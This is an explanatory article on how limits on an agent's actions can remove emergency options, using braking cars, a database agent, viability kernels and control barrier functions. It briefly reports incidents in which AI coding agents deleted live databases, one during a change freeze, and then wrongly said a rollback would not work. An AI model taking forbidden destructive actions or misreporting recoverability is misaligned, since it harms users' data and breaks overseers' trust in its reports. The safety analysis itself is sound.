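# How limits on an AI agent's actions can remove its emergency options

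## Action limits, emergencies and recoverable states

Designers of automated agents, from self-driving cars to programs that run a company's databases, usually let the agent do less than it could. A car's software may keep braking gentle for the passengers' comfort, and a database agent may have no permission to overwrite live records. Such limits make an agent smoother and easier to predict in ordinary conditions, but in an emergency they can rule out the only action that would prevent an accident. Researchers in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, have worked on this problem for decades, and some now apply the same ideas to software agents built on language models.

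A car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres per second. Its brakes and tyres can slow it at 8 metres per second squared, but its software limits braking to a comfortable 2. The car comes over a rise, and a lorry is standing in its lane 100 metres ahead. To stop, a vehicle needs a distance of at least v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its maximum deceleration; LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, derives the formula for the simplest case, a = 1. With full braking the car stops in 48 metres. At the software's limit it needs 193 metres, so it hits the lorry at about 69 kilometres an hour. Leaving swerving aside, the braking limit causes the collision, even though no part of the car malfunctions.

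### The basic terms

The vocabulary for such cases also applies to software. The second example is a database agent, a program built on a language model that issues commands to read, change, back up and restore a company's records.

The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For the car, it includes the car's speed and position, the grip of the road and the lorry's position. For the database agent, it includes the records, the backups and any scheduled deletions. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, point out that an agent sometimes cannot observe the whole state and has to decide on partial knowledge. The *action set* contains the actions available in a given state. For the car, these are combinations of steering, throttle and brake, and for the database agent, they are every command its credentials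 authorise. The *failure set* contains the states that the agent must never reach. The car fails when it touches the lorry, and the database agent fails when records are gone and no copy exists to restore them from.

An *action constraint* is a rule that removes some actions from the action set. An instruction may leave those actions available. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was an instruction, and the agent could still run the delete command. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which is much closer to an action constraint.

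A limit can also apply to how fast an action changes. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed, and passengers feel it as a lurch. Suppose the car may brake at its full 8 metres per second squared, but a jerk limit of 2 makes the deceleration build gradually. The car then reaches full braking only after four seconds, when it has already covered 90 metres, and its stopping distance rises from 48 metres to 98. For a database agent, the nearest equivalent is a limit on how quickly it may increase the rate at which it makes changes. This limit does similar damage if a fault is corrupting records faster than the agent can repair them.

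An *emergency action* is an action outside the normal range that the agent needs to avoid or lessen a failure. Examples are full braking for the car, and cutting off all users and restoring last night's copy for the database agent. A *fallback policy* is the behaviour that takes over when a check rejects the agent's own choice. The car might brake to a stop in its lane, and the database agent might stop writing and return to the last good copy. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a fallback policy for cars that abandons the journey and brings the vehicle to a "minimal-risk condition" within a finite time while following the safety rules.

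The check is part of a *safety filter*, which examines each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to failure. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, divide the filter into a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme. The monitor predicts whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. If it would, the action goes through; otherwise, the intervention scheme substitutes an action that passes, which may be the fallback itself. For the car, the monitor checks whether it could still brake to a halt a moment later, and for a delete command, whether a restorable copy would remain. In most existing filters, control switches from the agent's choice to the replacement in one step, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026).

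Filters of this kind already save lives. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter, which fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how an automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A gentle pull-up would not have been enough, because the aircraft was descending at more than 900 feet a second.

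### Limits from physics, comfort and caution

Whether a designer can lift a limit depends on where it comes from. Some limits are physical and hold even in an emergency. A motor has a maximum torque, a tyre has a maximum grip, and the speed of the disks and network limits how quickly a database can be restored.

A *comfort constraint* keeps a machine's behaviour smooth or tolerable, well within what it can physically do. Examples are the car's cap of 2 metres per second squared and a ban on heavy maintenance work during office hours to keep a company's website fast. Hsu and colleagues count user comfort as part of the performance objective, along with completion time and energy use. On that view, a controller can trade comfort against other goals but must always meet the safety condition. A designer who writes comfort as a fixed limit on actions gives it the same priority as safety, and the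 car then keeps to its cap even when exceeding it would prevent a crash.

A *conservatism constraint* forbids drastic, unusual or uncertain actions as a precaution. The car's software may block full braking unless two sensors agree, and the database agent may need a person's approval before it overwrites live data. A designer can lift such a rule in an emergency only if something in the system can tell a real emergency from an apparent one.

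Caution can also mean assuming the worst about whatever the agent does not know, which works differently from forbidding drastic actions. Hsu and colleagues distinguish a robust guarantee, under which the agent avoids failure for every value of the unknowns within stated bounds, from a probabilistic one, under which it avoids failure with at least a stated probability. They accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about using one for cars, because the worst events on the road are rare enough for a statistical assessment to miss. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that robust guarantees can cause problems too, because rigidly pessimistic assumptions about what other people might do often make a machine over-cautious even in ordinary encounters. Some prototype self-driving cars took the off-ramp because they could not find a provably safe gap on a moderately busy motorway.

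Worst-case assumptions make an agent slow and hesitant but leave its emergency actions intact, whereas a ban on drastic actions lets it act quickly in normal times but weakens it in an emergency. The car example shows how the two interact. Suppose the car can see 100 metres ahead and assumes that a stationary lorry may be just beyond that. If it may brake only gently, it must keep to 72 kilometres an hour to be sure of stopping in time. With full braking, it could drive at 144. The limit on braking therefore does no harm in this case if the car drives slowly enough, but it is dangerous if designers impose it without reducing the car's speed.

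### Failed, doomed and recoverable states

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, 30 metres from a lorry, has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A *failed* state lies in the failure set. A *doomed* state is outside that set, but every course of action open to the agent leads into it. A *recoverable* state is one from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids failure forever. The set of all recoverable states is called the viability kernel. Roboticists call doomed states *inevitable collision states*, after a paper of that name that defines them for both fixed and moving obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The follower may be slightly more than 30 metres away but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

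A failure can become unavoidable long before it happens. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors, where it may have no way to avoid a crash. In that case, every position in the cave is doomed, and so is every position outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid flying in. On a straight road, the doomed stretch in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the vehicle's speed.

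The set of states from which the car cannot avoid a crash also grows when fewer actions are allowed. With full braking, a crash becomes unavoidable 48 metres before the lorry. If a rule allows only gentle braking, that distance increases to 193 metres. For the 145 metres in between, which take more than five seconds to drive, the car could still avoid the crash by braking fully, but the rule forbids it.

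In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to car rental businesses, with a single command to the servers of Railway, a cloud company. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that command used to take effect at once and could not be undone, but now every deletion waits 48 hours and the user can cancel it. During the wait the database is recoverable, because "cancel" is in the action set. If a cautious designer takes the cancel command away from the agent, no person is watching and no other copy exists, the database is doomed during the wait even though every record is still in place.

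People and agents also misjudge which kind of state they are in. Replit's agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. In the PocketOS case, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Railway had suggested in its first messages that the data were beyond recovery. Railway later restored them, apparently in full. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface, although Railway also keeps copies off site. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on who is acting, since a customer with only that interface had no command to restore the data, while Railway's engineers could still do so.

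An agent that can no longer avoid a failure can still make choices that lessen the harm, which is called *mitigation*. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, modelled a hopping robot whose leg could land only at angles between 0 and 30 degrees. Below a certain hopping height, the robot could only hop lower and lower until it fell, but it could still choose between falling at once and stumbling on for several steps. Similarly, the car at 30 metres cannot avoid hitting the lorry, but it hits at about 61 kilometres an hour if it brakes fully, compared with 92 under the gentle limit.

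A check that looks only one step ahead cannot detect that failure has become unavoidable. Suppose the car's software decides ten times a second and rejects any action that would cause contact within the next tenth. The car covers 2.8 metres in that time, so the check rejects nothing until the lorry is less than 3 metres away, but the last chance to stop was at 48 metres. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a rule to stay out of the failure set at each step may eventually become impossible to obey. A sound check has to look further ahead, and *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) adds that nobody knows in advance how far. It describes an alternative, which is to work out beforehand a set of states that the agent can always stay inside. The same problem arises when an agent deletes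 old database backups to free space. No single deletion loses a live record, so a check for lost records would let the agent delete every backup, and there would be nothing to restore from if a disk then failed.

Safety filters deal with the unknown horizon by checking that a fallback would still work after each action, for example that the car could brake to a standstill and stay there safely. A fallback policy's *fallback-recoverable set* is the set of states from which that policy avoids failure. It is never larger than the set of all recoverable states and may be much smaller, so, as Bajcsy and Fisac note, a filter with a weak fallback has to intervene often. The filter must step in 193 metres before the lorry if the car's fallback is to brake gently, but can wait until about 48 metres if the fallback is to brake fully.

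### The two errors

A *false alarm* occurs when a system detects a danger that does not exist. A car may mistake a drifting plastic bag for an obstacle and brake hard in front of the vehicle behind. A database agent may mistake an empty search result for lost data and overwrite healthy records with last night's copy, destroying a day's work. Something similar may have happened at Replit, where the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked at empty query results. An agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and this agent was also wrong about the rollback.

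A designer therefore has to weigh the risk of acting drastically when nothing is wrong against the risk of failing to act when something is. With a given set of sensors, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm that the emergency action would avert and C the harm it does if the danger is not real. Acting is worth it when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). If a missed emergency does 99 times as much harm as a needless intervention, the agent should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. If a rule forbids the emergency action whatever the evidence, the agent cannot take it however likely the danger is. This trade-off figured in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

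A designer can also lower C. If the database agent saves a copy of the current records before it restores old ones, a false alarm wastes some time but does little other harm. Railway's 48-hour delay works similarly, keeping deletion available while making a mistaken deletion easy to reverse.

Waiting to avoid risking either error is itself an action, and its consequences depend on what happens in the meantime. LaValle notes that for a system without drift, one that stays put when its controls are idle, the region of inevitable collision is no larger than the obstacles. Such a system has no doomed states, because it can stop and be safe at any point before it fails. A robot vacuum cleaner in an empty room comes close to this. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres for every second its software spends deciding. A database also changes while an agent waits. Users keep writing to it,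 faults spread from one table to the next, and a deletion on a 48-hour timer goes ahead unless somebody cancels it.

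## How action limits shrink the viability kernel

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded viability theory, the study of systems that have to stay within set bounds for as long as they run. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) date its beginning to 1976 and trace it to the title of a book by the biologist Jacques Monod, *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" became a rule that allows several possible futures from each state, and "necessity" became the bounds the system must respect at every instant. A designer fixes a property, such as never colliding, and then looks for all the states from which the system can have it. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can avoid ever failing.

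Let F be the failure set, A(x) the set of actions allowed in state x, and f(x, a) the state that follows action a in state x. Time passes in steps, and doing nothing counts as an action. The viability kernel V(A) contains every state from which some infinite sequence of allowed actions keeps the system out of F.

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017), which computes kernels for miniature race cars, uses an equivalent one-step definition. The kernel is the largest set of non-failed states in which every state has an allowed action leading to a state in the same set. An agent in this set can avoid failure forever by always choosing such an action. Conversely, if a sequence of actions avoids failure forever, the rest of the sequence still avoids failure after the first step, so the first action must have led to a recoverable state. A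 computer can check the one-step condition without simulating an endless future.

### Trimming away the doomed states

Patrick Saint-Pierre, one of Aubin's co-authors, devised an algorithm that finds the kernel by elimination. It starts with K₀, the set of all states outside F. Each pass then removes every state whose allowed actions all lead out of the current set:

Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : some a in A(x) has f(x, a) in Kₙ}

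After n passes, the set contains exactly the states from which the agent can avoid failure for n more steps. The algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing. Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2018), in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, point out that it must stop after finitely many passes if there are finitely many states, because every pass before the last removes at least one state.

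Suppose the database agent can install a new version of the company's software, and the new version has a bug that writes errors into the records. Six states are enough to describe the situation.

| State | Situation | Allowed actions and results | Recoverable with rollback? | Recoverable without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | The old version is running and the records are sound | Wait → Steady; install → Updating; lock → Locked | Yes | Yes |
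| Updating | The new version is going in and the agent cannot interrupt it | Continue → Corrupting | Yes | No |
| Corrupting | Errors are entering the records, but last night's copy is good | Roll back → Steady; continue → Overwritten | Yes | No |
| Overwritten | The nightly backup has replaced the good copy with a faulty one | Continue → Lost | No | No |
| Locked | Nothing can change the records or the copy until a person unlocks them | Wait → Locked | Yes | Yes |
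| Lost | Errors have reached every record and no good copy exists | None: this is the failure set | No | No |

With rollback available, the algorithm starts with the five states other than Lost. The first pass removes Overwritten, whose only action leads to Lost. The second pass removes nothing, because Corrupting still has a way back to Steady and every other remaining state has an action that stays inside the set. The kernel therefore consists of Steady, Updating, Corrupting and Locked.

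Now an administrator, worried about agents overwriting live data, removes the rollback command. The first pass removes Overwritten, as before. The second removes Corrupting, which can now only continue to Overwritten. The third removes Updating, which leads only to Corrupting, and the fourth removes nothing. Deleting one action has cut the kernel from four states to two. Updating is no longer recoverable, even though the agent never had a rollback command in that state, because its safety depended on a rollback one step later, in Corrupting.

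Steady is still recoverable, but installing the new version will now lead to the loss of the data. The agent can stay safe only by never installing it, much as a car with gentle brakes can stay safe only by driving slowly. An agent that does not know about the bug has no reason to avoid the installation. A safe course always exists from a state in the kernel, but the agent still has to find it.

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, trim state-action pairs instead of states alone, so their version of the algorithm also lists the safe actions in each state. In the example, Steady stays in the kernel but its safe actions fall from three to two, a loss that a designer who compares only the kernels would miss.

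### When a limit costs nothing

Removing an action can never enlarge the kernel. Let B be a stricter rule than A, so that every action in B(x) is also in A(x), for every state x. If a state lies in V(B), some sequence of actions allowed under B avoids failure forever. A also allows every action in that sequence, so the state lies in V(A) too. V(B) is therefore a subset of V(A). The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026) describes a kernel of recoverable bodily states that grows as doctors gain treatments and shrinks as they lose them. A new treatment may leave the kernel unchanged if it saves only patients whom existing treatments could already save.

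The proof concerns what an agent could do, but real agents make mistakes. Removing the install command would protect a database agent that does not know about the bug, and removing the delete command would have prevented the worst mistake Replit's agent made. A limit can therefore make failures rarer in practice while leaving the kernel the same or even shrinking it. It is useful to distinguish limits that block only mistakes from limits that also block rescues, and there is an exact test for doing so.

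The stricter rule B leaves the kernel unchanged if and only if every state in V(A) has at least one action allowed under B that leads to a state in V(A).

For the "if" part, a system that starts anywhere in V(A) and keeps taking such actions never leaves V(A), so it never fails, and its starting state belongs to V(B). Since V(B) cannot be larger than V(A), the two are equal. For the "only if" part, suppose the two kernels are equal. From any state in them, some sequence of actions allowed under B avoids failure. After the first action, the rest of the sequence still avoids failure, so that action led to a state in V(B), which equals V(A). In their work on learning safety constraints, Massiani and colleagues state the main step more generally. A designer can discard actions from a safe set of state-action pairs as long as every state in it keeps at least one action.

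How much a rule shrinks the kernel therefore depends much more on which actions it removes, and in which states, than on how many. A designer could delete four of the eight actions in the table (install, lock, and "continue" in both Corrupting and Overwritten) without losing any recoverable states, whereas deleting rollback alone halves the kernel. Those four deletions would still make the agent nearly useless, since it could never install anything, but the kernel measures only whether the agent can avoid failure.

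Limits that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the agent could also lock the database while it is in Corrupting, and that locking led to a safe state. Removing either rollback or locking would then be harmless, because the agent could still use the other. Removing both would make Corrupting and Updating doomed. If a data team bans rollbacks and an operations team bans locking, each can correctly find that its own rule is harmless, yet the agent can still end up unable to reach a safe state. A designer therefore has to test all the rules together.

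Massiani and colleagues provide some evidence of how many safe actions a rule can exclude while still keeping a system safe. They trained a constraint for a simple model of a hovering vehicle, with one state variable and one action. After 20 practice runs, the learned constraint covered 43 per cent less than the full set of safe state-action pairs, yet it kept the vehicle safe from nearly every state in the kernel. Under the constraint, the vehicle's actions differed from the best safe ones by 2 per cent of the action range on average. This worked because the vehicle had a fixed controller, so the constraint needed to be accurate only where that controller would otherwise have taken a dangerous action. When they replaced the controller with one that picked actions at random, the constraint had to cover almost the whole safe set.

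A limit can even improve performance if it removes only actions that lead out of the kernel. Liniger and Lygeros simulated a race car whose planner chose among short candidate paths. The car averaged 8.77 seconds per lap when the planner required only that each path stay on the track, and 8.39 seconds when it required the car to stay inside a finely computed kernel. Without the kernel requirement, the planner kept choosing paths that made the most progress over the next half-second but often led to states from which the car could not avoid leaving the track.

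A limit can pass the no-loss test and still leave little margin for error. Heim and Spröwitz compared two models of a running leg, one with a simple spring and one with a jointed, nonlinear spring. The same states were recoverable in both, but the jointed leg had many more safe actions. They also considered an extreme case in which each state has exactly one safe action. The kernel is then as large as it could be, but only one control policy stays safe, and a small error in sensing or in the model can lead to a fall. A limit that left only one safe action in each state would pass the no-loss test and produce this extreme case.

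### Stopping a car at 20 metres per second

In this example, a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) and can brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. That limit and the two jerk limits used below come from Uber's self-driving programme, which ran the test car that crashed in Tempe.

If braking takes full effect at once, the car needs v²/2a = 400/14 = 28.6 metres. A jerk limit J makes the deceleration build up over a/J seconds. While it builds, the car covers va/J − a³/6J² metres and slows by a²/2J. Adding the distance it then needs to stop at full braking gives

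D = v²/2a + va/2J − a³/24J²

provided that the car is still moving when it reaches full braking. With J at 20 metres per second cubed, the build-up takes 0.35 seconds and the car stops in 32.0 metres. With J at 5, the build-up takes 1.4 seconds and the stopping distance is 42.0 metres. If the software also waits one second before it starts to brake, the car travels another 20 metres first and needs 62.0 metres in all.

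The middle term of the formula is the distance the car covers in a/2J seconds at its original speed. A jerk limit therefore acts much like a delay of half the build-up time, or 0.7 seconds when J is 5. It also reduces the benefit of strong brakes. Doubling the braking limit to 14 would cut the stopping distance from 28.6 metres to 14.3 if the brakes reached full force instantly. Under a jerk limit of 5, it would cut the distance only from 42.0 metres to 37.7, and the jerk limit would account for more of that distance than the braking limit.

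Each state of the braking car is a point on a graph of speed against distance. With instant braking and a braking limit of a, a car at distance d is recoverable if its speed is at most √(2ad). The area under that curve, out to a distance D, is (2/3)√(2a)·D^(3/2), so the recoverable area is proportional to the square root of the braking limit. Halving the limit leaves 71 per cent of the area, and quartering it leaves half.

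The doomed area grows faster as the braking limit falls. If the car's top speed is V, the doomed states cover an area of V³/6a, and cutting the braking limit a to a quarter makes that area four times as large. Neither area is a probability of crashing, since cars spend most of their time far from the boundary, where a comfort limit does no harm. At 20 metres per second and 100 metres from the obstacle, a car deciding ten times a second could coast for a step and still have ample room to stop, so a ban on hard braking in that state passes the no-loss test. On the boundary, full braking is the only action that keeps the car in the kernel. The corresponding condition in continuous time also applies at the boundary, and control barrier functions turn it into a formula for checking each action.

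With a jerk limit, whether a car is recoverable depends on its current acceleration as well as its distance and speed. Suppose three cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, each with a jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed. The first is already braking at 7 metres per second squared and needs 28.6 metres to stop. The second is coasting and needs 42.0 metres. The third is speeding up at 2 metres per second squared and needs 51.5 metres, because it must stop accelerating before it can brake. If the obstacle is 35 metres away, only the first car can avoid it. Current acceleration is therefore part of the state, and the action is now the rate at which acceleration changes, so the kernel is a region in three dimensions instead of two.

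La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) prove in *VBOC* that if a robot arm can recover from a given position while moving at some velocity, it can also recover from that position at any fraction of that velocity. The proof assumes that the motors can hold the arm still against gravity in every position. If a torque limit makes them too weak to do this, the guarantee no longer holds, and slowing down may not be safe.

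### Kernels for the worst case

So far, each action has had a single known result. But the result can also depend on things the agent does not control, which we call w. For example, a road may be wetter than the car's software predicts, or a disk may fail while the database agent waits. The *discriminating kernel*, or robust kernel, is the largest set of non-failed states in which the agent can stay whatever values w takes. The trimming algorithm finds this kernel if each pass keeps a state only when, for every possible w, some allowed action leads from that state back into the current set.

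Each extra possibility for w adds a condition that a state must meet, so a more pessimistic assumption can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it. If rain might reduce the car's braking from 7 metres per second squared to 4, the worst-case stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 28.6 metres to 50.0. A jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed raises it further, to 57.9 metres. The no-loss test still applies, but each state in the robust kernel must now keep a suitable action for every w.

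Suppose a disk fault can move the database from Steady to Corrupting while the agent waits. With rollback available, all four states stay in the robust kernel, since the agent can undo the damage each time. Without rollback, Steady stays in the kernel only because the agent can lock the database. When there were no faults and rollback was available, locking was one of the four actions that a designer could delete without shrinking the kernel. With faults and no rollback, deleting it leaves Locked as the only recoverable state.

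How much the agent can still do in Steady depends on what it knows when it acts. The discriminating kernel is defined for an agent that can see the current disturbance w, so that agent can keep the database open and lock it when a fault arrives. Liniger and Lygeros mention a related set, the leadership kernel, for an agent that cannot see the current disturbance. That agent would have to lock the database at once, even though nothing had gone wrong. Faster fault detection would let it keep the database open for longer, with no change to its commands.

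The effects can be large, as the race cars show. Liniger and Lygeros divided a model track into a grid of positions, headings and driving modes. Only about 35 per cent of the grid points on the track belonged to the plain kernel. From the rest, the car was bound to leave the track. They then calculated a robust kernel by treating the grid's rounding error as an opponent that could push the car slightly off course. This kernel was smaller than the plain one, but the difference narrowed as they made the grid finer and the rounding errors shrank. Part of the difference therefore came from the method of calculation rather than from the car or the track.

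### The cost of computing a kernel

With 100 values per variable, a grid of distance and speed has 10,000 points. Adding acceleration to account for a jerk limit raises that to a million, and a system with 13 variables would need 10²⁶ points. Liniger and Lygeros's race-car model had only four variables, one of them a coarse list of driving modes, but they still used grids of about 65 million and 157 million points. On a four-core computer, the plain kernel took five hours to compute on the coarser grid and twelve on the finer one. The robust kernel took more than four and a half days on the finer grid. Once the kernel was computed, the planner's median time per decision fell from 44 milliseconds to about one.

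Several methods avoid full grids. Heim and Spröwitz report that faster methods for particular classes of system generally reach six to ten dimensions. La Rocca and colleagues compute only states on the edge of the kernel and train a neural network on them. In tests on robot arms with up to three joints (six state variables), their method was more than twice as accurate as the best alternative for the same computing time. Other methods train a network to estimate how close the system will come to failure under the best possible control. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that one of these, DeepReach, handles more dimensions than grids do but needs a lot of data for complicated systems.

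*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer method on a 13-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone and an artificial 40-dimensional system. The method computes the states from which failure within a fixed period is unavoidable, which is a weaker result than finding the states that can stay safe forever. Training examples are sparse in so many dimensions, and an error can label an unsafe state safe. As a precaution, Lee and colleagues make two estimates for each state, one from a simulated run, and train the network on the more pessimistic one.

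Grid-based methods can also mistake doomed states for recoverable ones. Bouguerra and colleagues show that a path between two permitted grid points may pass through an obstacle, and that the standard algorithm keeps a state if it leads only near a recoverable grid point. Their version corrects for both problems and errs on the side of caution. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that the usual grid methods guarantee a correct answer only as the spacing shrinks to zero, and offers a method that doesn't underestimate the set of doomed states at any spacing.

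These errors matter when a designer calculates which recoverable states a limit removes by comparing the kernels with and without it. If the error is larger than the layer of states that a comfort limit removes, the result may show no loss. Exact formulas avoid this problem for the braking car. For a language-model agent with thousands of possible commands, nobody can list all the states, so a designer can at best check whether particular dangerous situations still have a way out.

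### Outside the kernel

Some states are doomed only because of a rule, and lifting the rule in time makes them recoverable. If a person restores the rollback command while the database is in Corrupting, the agent can still save the records. Aubin and colleagues call this problem restoring viability, and they study how to change a system or its constraints when the system cannot satisfy them.

When failure is unavoidable under any rule, the kernel gives no further guidance, because it treats all failures alike, however severe. Suppose an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The car cannot stop in time even with instant braking, so its state is outside the kernel under every limit discussed above. It hits the obstacle at 25 kilometres an hour with instant braking, at 36 with a jerk limit of 20, and at 56 with a limit of 5. If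 it also waits a second before braking, it hits at 71.

For the same reason, the no-loss test permits any restriction on actions in doomed states. A rule that forbade braking when a crash was unavoidable would pass. So would a rule that stopped the database agent in Overwritten from exporting the undamaged records, even though the export might save half of the company's data. A designer who relied on the test alone could remove every way of limiting the damage without noticing.

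Training an agent to avoid failure can also ignore how much harm each failure does. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough fixed penalty for failing produces a controller that stays safe wherever it can. The penalty is the same for every failure and counts for less the later the failure happens. Outside the kernel, a large penalty therefore encourages the controller to delay failure, even if failing earlier would do less harm.

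Heim and Spröwitz argue in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* that engineers should build robots that can "fall with grace". Such a robot should be sturdy enough to survive a fall and should still have meaningful choices once a fall is certain, because they argue that these choices help it learn. They trained a simulated hopping robot from 50 randomly chosen initial control policies, starting it either only in recoverable states or in a mixture that included unrecoverable ones. The mixture led to 60 per cent more successful trials. A robot that can stumble for a few steps before it falls gets some information about which actions are better, whereas one that always falls at once learns nothing from the attempt.

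The experiment measured learning, so it is only indirect evidence about reducing harm. Heim and Spröwitz attribute the robot's choices to its physical design rather than its controller, but a software limit can remove such choices just as a stiff joint can.

A designer can account for mitigation by computing several kernels, each for a different degree of failure. If the failure set contains only impacts above 30 kilometres an hour, the car at 20 metres per second can avoid failure from 23.6 metres away with instant braking, but needs 37.0 metres with a jerk limit of 5. Between those distances, the jerk limit causes a serious collision where instant braking would have led to a minor one or none.

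## What control barrier functions show when actions are limited

Computing a viability kernel on a grid works only for systems with a few variables. Engineers therefore often choose a safe set by hand, write it as a formula and check each action against it. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematics to Mitio Nagumo's work in the 1940s, and its popularity among control engineers to a 2014 paper on cruise control.

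The formula is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a car that must stay 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front, h is the gap minus the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. The filter allows an action u only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that action, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. On the boundary, h is zero, so the action must not reduce it. Inside the safe set, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If γ is 1 per second, the car can lose at most 63 per cent of its remaining margin in any one second, so the margin never reaches zero.

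*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) defines h as a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one allowed action that meets this condition. A controller keeps the system in the safe set if it always picks such an action and its choices do not jump abruptly as the state changes. A safe set with a valid barrier function therefore lies inside the viability kernel, though it may be much smaller.

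Whether h is valid depends on the action set. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give a simple example. A quantity x grows at the rate x + u, the controller can set u anywhere between −1 and 1, and x must not exceed 2. The obvious choice, h = 2 − x, is invalid because when x is 2, it grows at a rate of at least 1 whatever the controller does, so no allowed action meets the condition. If u could go as low as −2, the controller could hold x at 2, and h would be valid. With the tighter limit, the controller can halt the growth only while x is 1 or less, so the viability kernel ends at 1. From any state between 1 and 2, x will eventually exceed 2 whatever the controller does, even though h is still positive there. A designer who proves a barrier function valid for a machine's full range of actions, and later adds a comfort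 limit, has to prove it valid again for the smaller range.

### Choosing the nearest safe action

Most filters of this type solve a *quadratic program*, a small optimisation problem that finds the permitted action with the smallest squared difference from the one the agent proposed. The conditions on the action must be linear, and the barrier condition usually is for vehicles and robots, because forces change their speeds in proportion. Ames and colleagues report that controllers built on such programs have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

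With a single action, the solution is a one-line formula. Let a car at speed v follow a lorry that holds a steady speed v_l, with a gap D between them, and let u be the car's acceleration. The safety function is h = D − 1.8v. The gap changes at the rate v_l − v, so the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ (v_l − v + γh)/1.8

The nearest safe action is either the acceleration that the agent proposed or the right-hand side, whichever is lower.

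Suppose the car travels at 22 metres per second and the lorry at 10, with a gap of 39.6 metres, which the car covers in exactly 1.8 seconds. The margin h is zero, so the car must brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 metres per second squared, which is possible if its brakes can reach 7. If a comfort limit allows only 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or 2.45 metres per second squared), no action satisfies both the limit and the safety condition. The program then has no solution (it is *infeasible*), so the designer must decide in advance what the car does next.

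A common workaround is to leave the limit out of the program and cut the answer down to the limit afterwards. The car then brakes at 2.45 metres per second squared and comes within 1.8 seconds of the lorry. It still avoids a collision, because it needs 29.4 metres to slow to the lorry's speed and has 39.6. If the lorry were stationary, the car would hit it at 61 kilometres an hour under the same clipped braking, whereas braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in 34.6 metres. A designer can conclude from infeasibility only that the guarantee no longer holds, since the physical consequences range from a short headway to a serious crash.

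### Cruise control with a comfort limit

Ames and colleagues ran into this conflict in a simulated cruise-control system. They wanted the car to reach 22 metres per second when traffic allowed and to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind any vehicle ahead. The 1.8 seconds comes from a driver's rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres an hour. The car started at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second.

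The quadratic program included *slack* for the speed target, an extra variable that lets the controller miss the target in exchange for a penalty. The headway requirement had no slack. This first controller kept its distance and settled at the slower vehicle's speed, but it accelerated and braked beyond typical comfort limits because the program did not restrict the force at the wheels.

They then limited that force to 0.25 g in both directions. The old barrier function could now require more braking than the limit allowed, so they replaced it with one that compares the current gap with the largest gap the car would need if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could and the car braked at 0.25 g. With the new function, the car reached its target speed more slowly and began braking earlier. It maintained the required headway and stayed within the comfort limit throughout the simulation.

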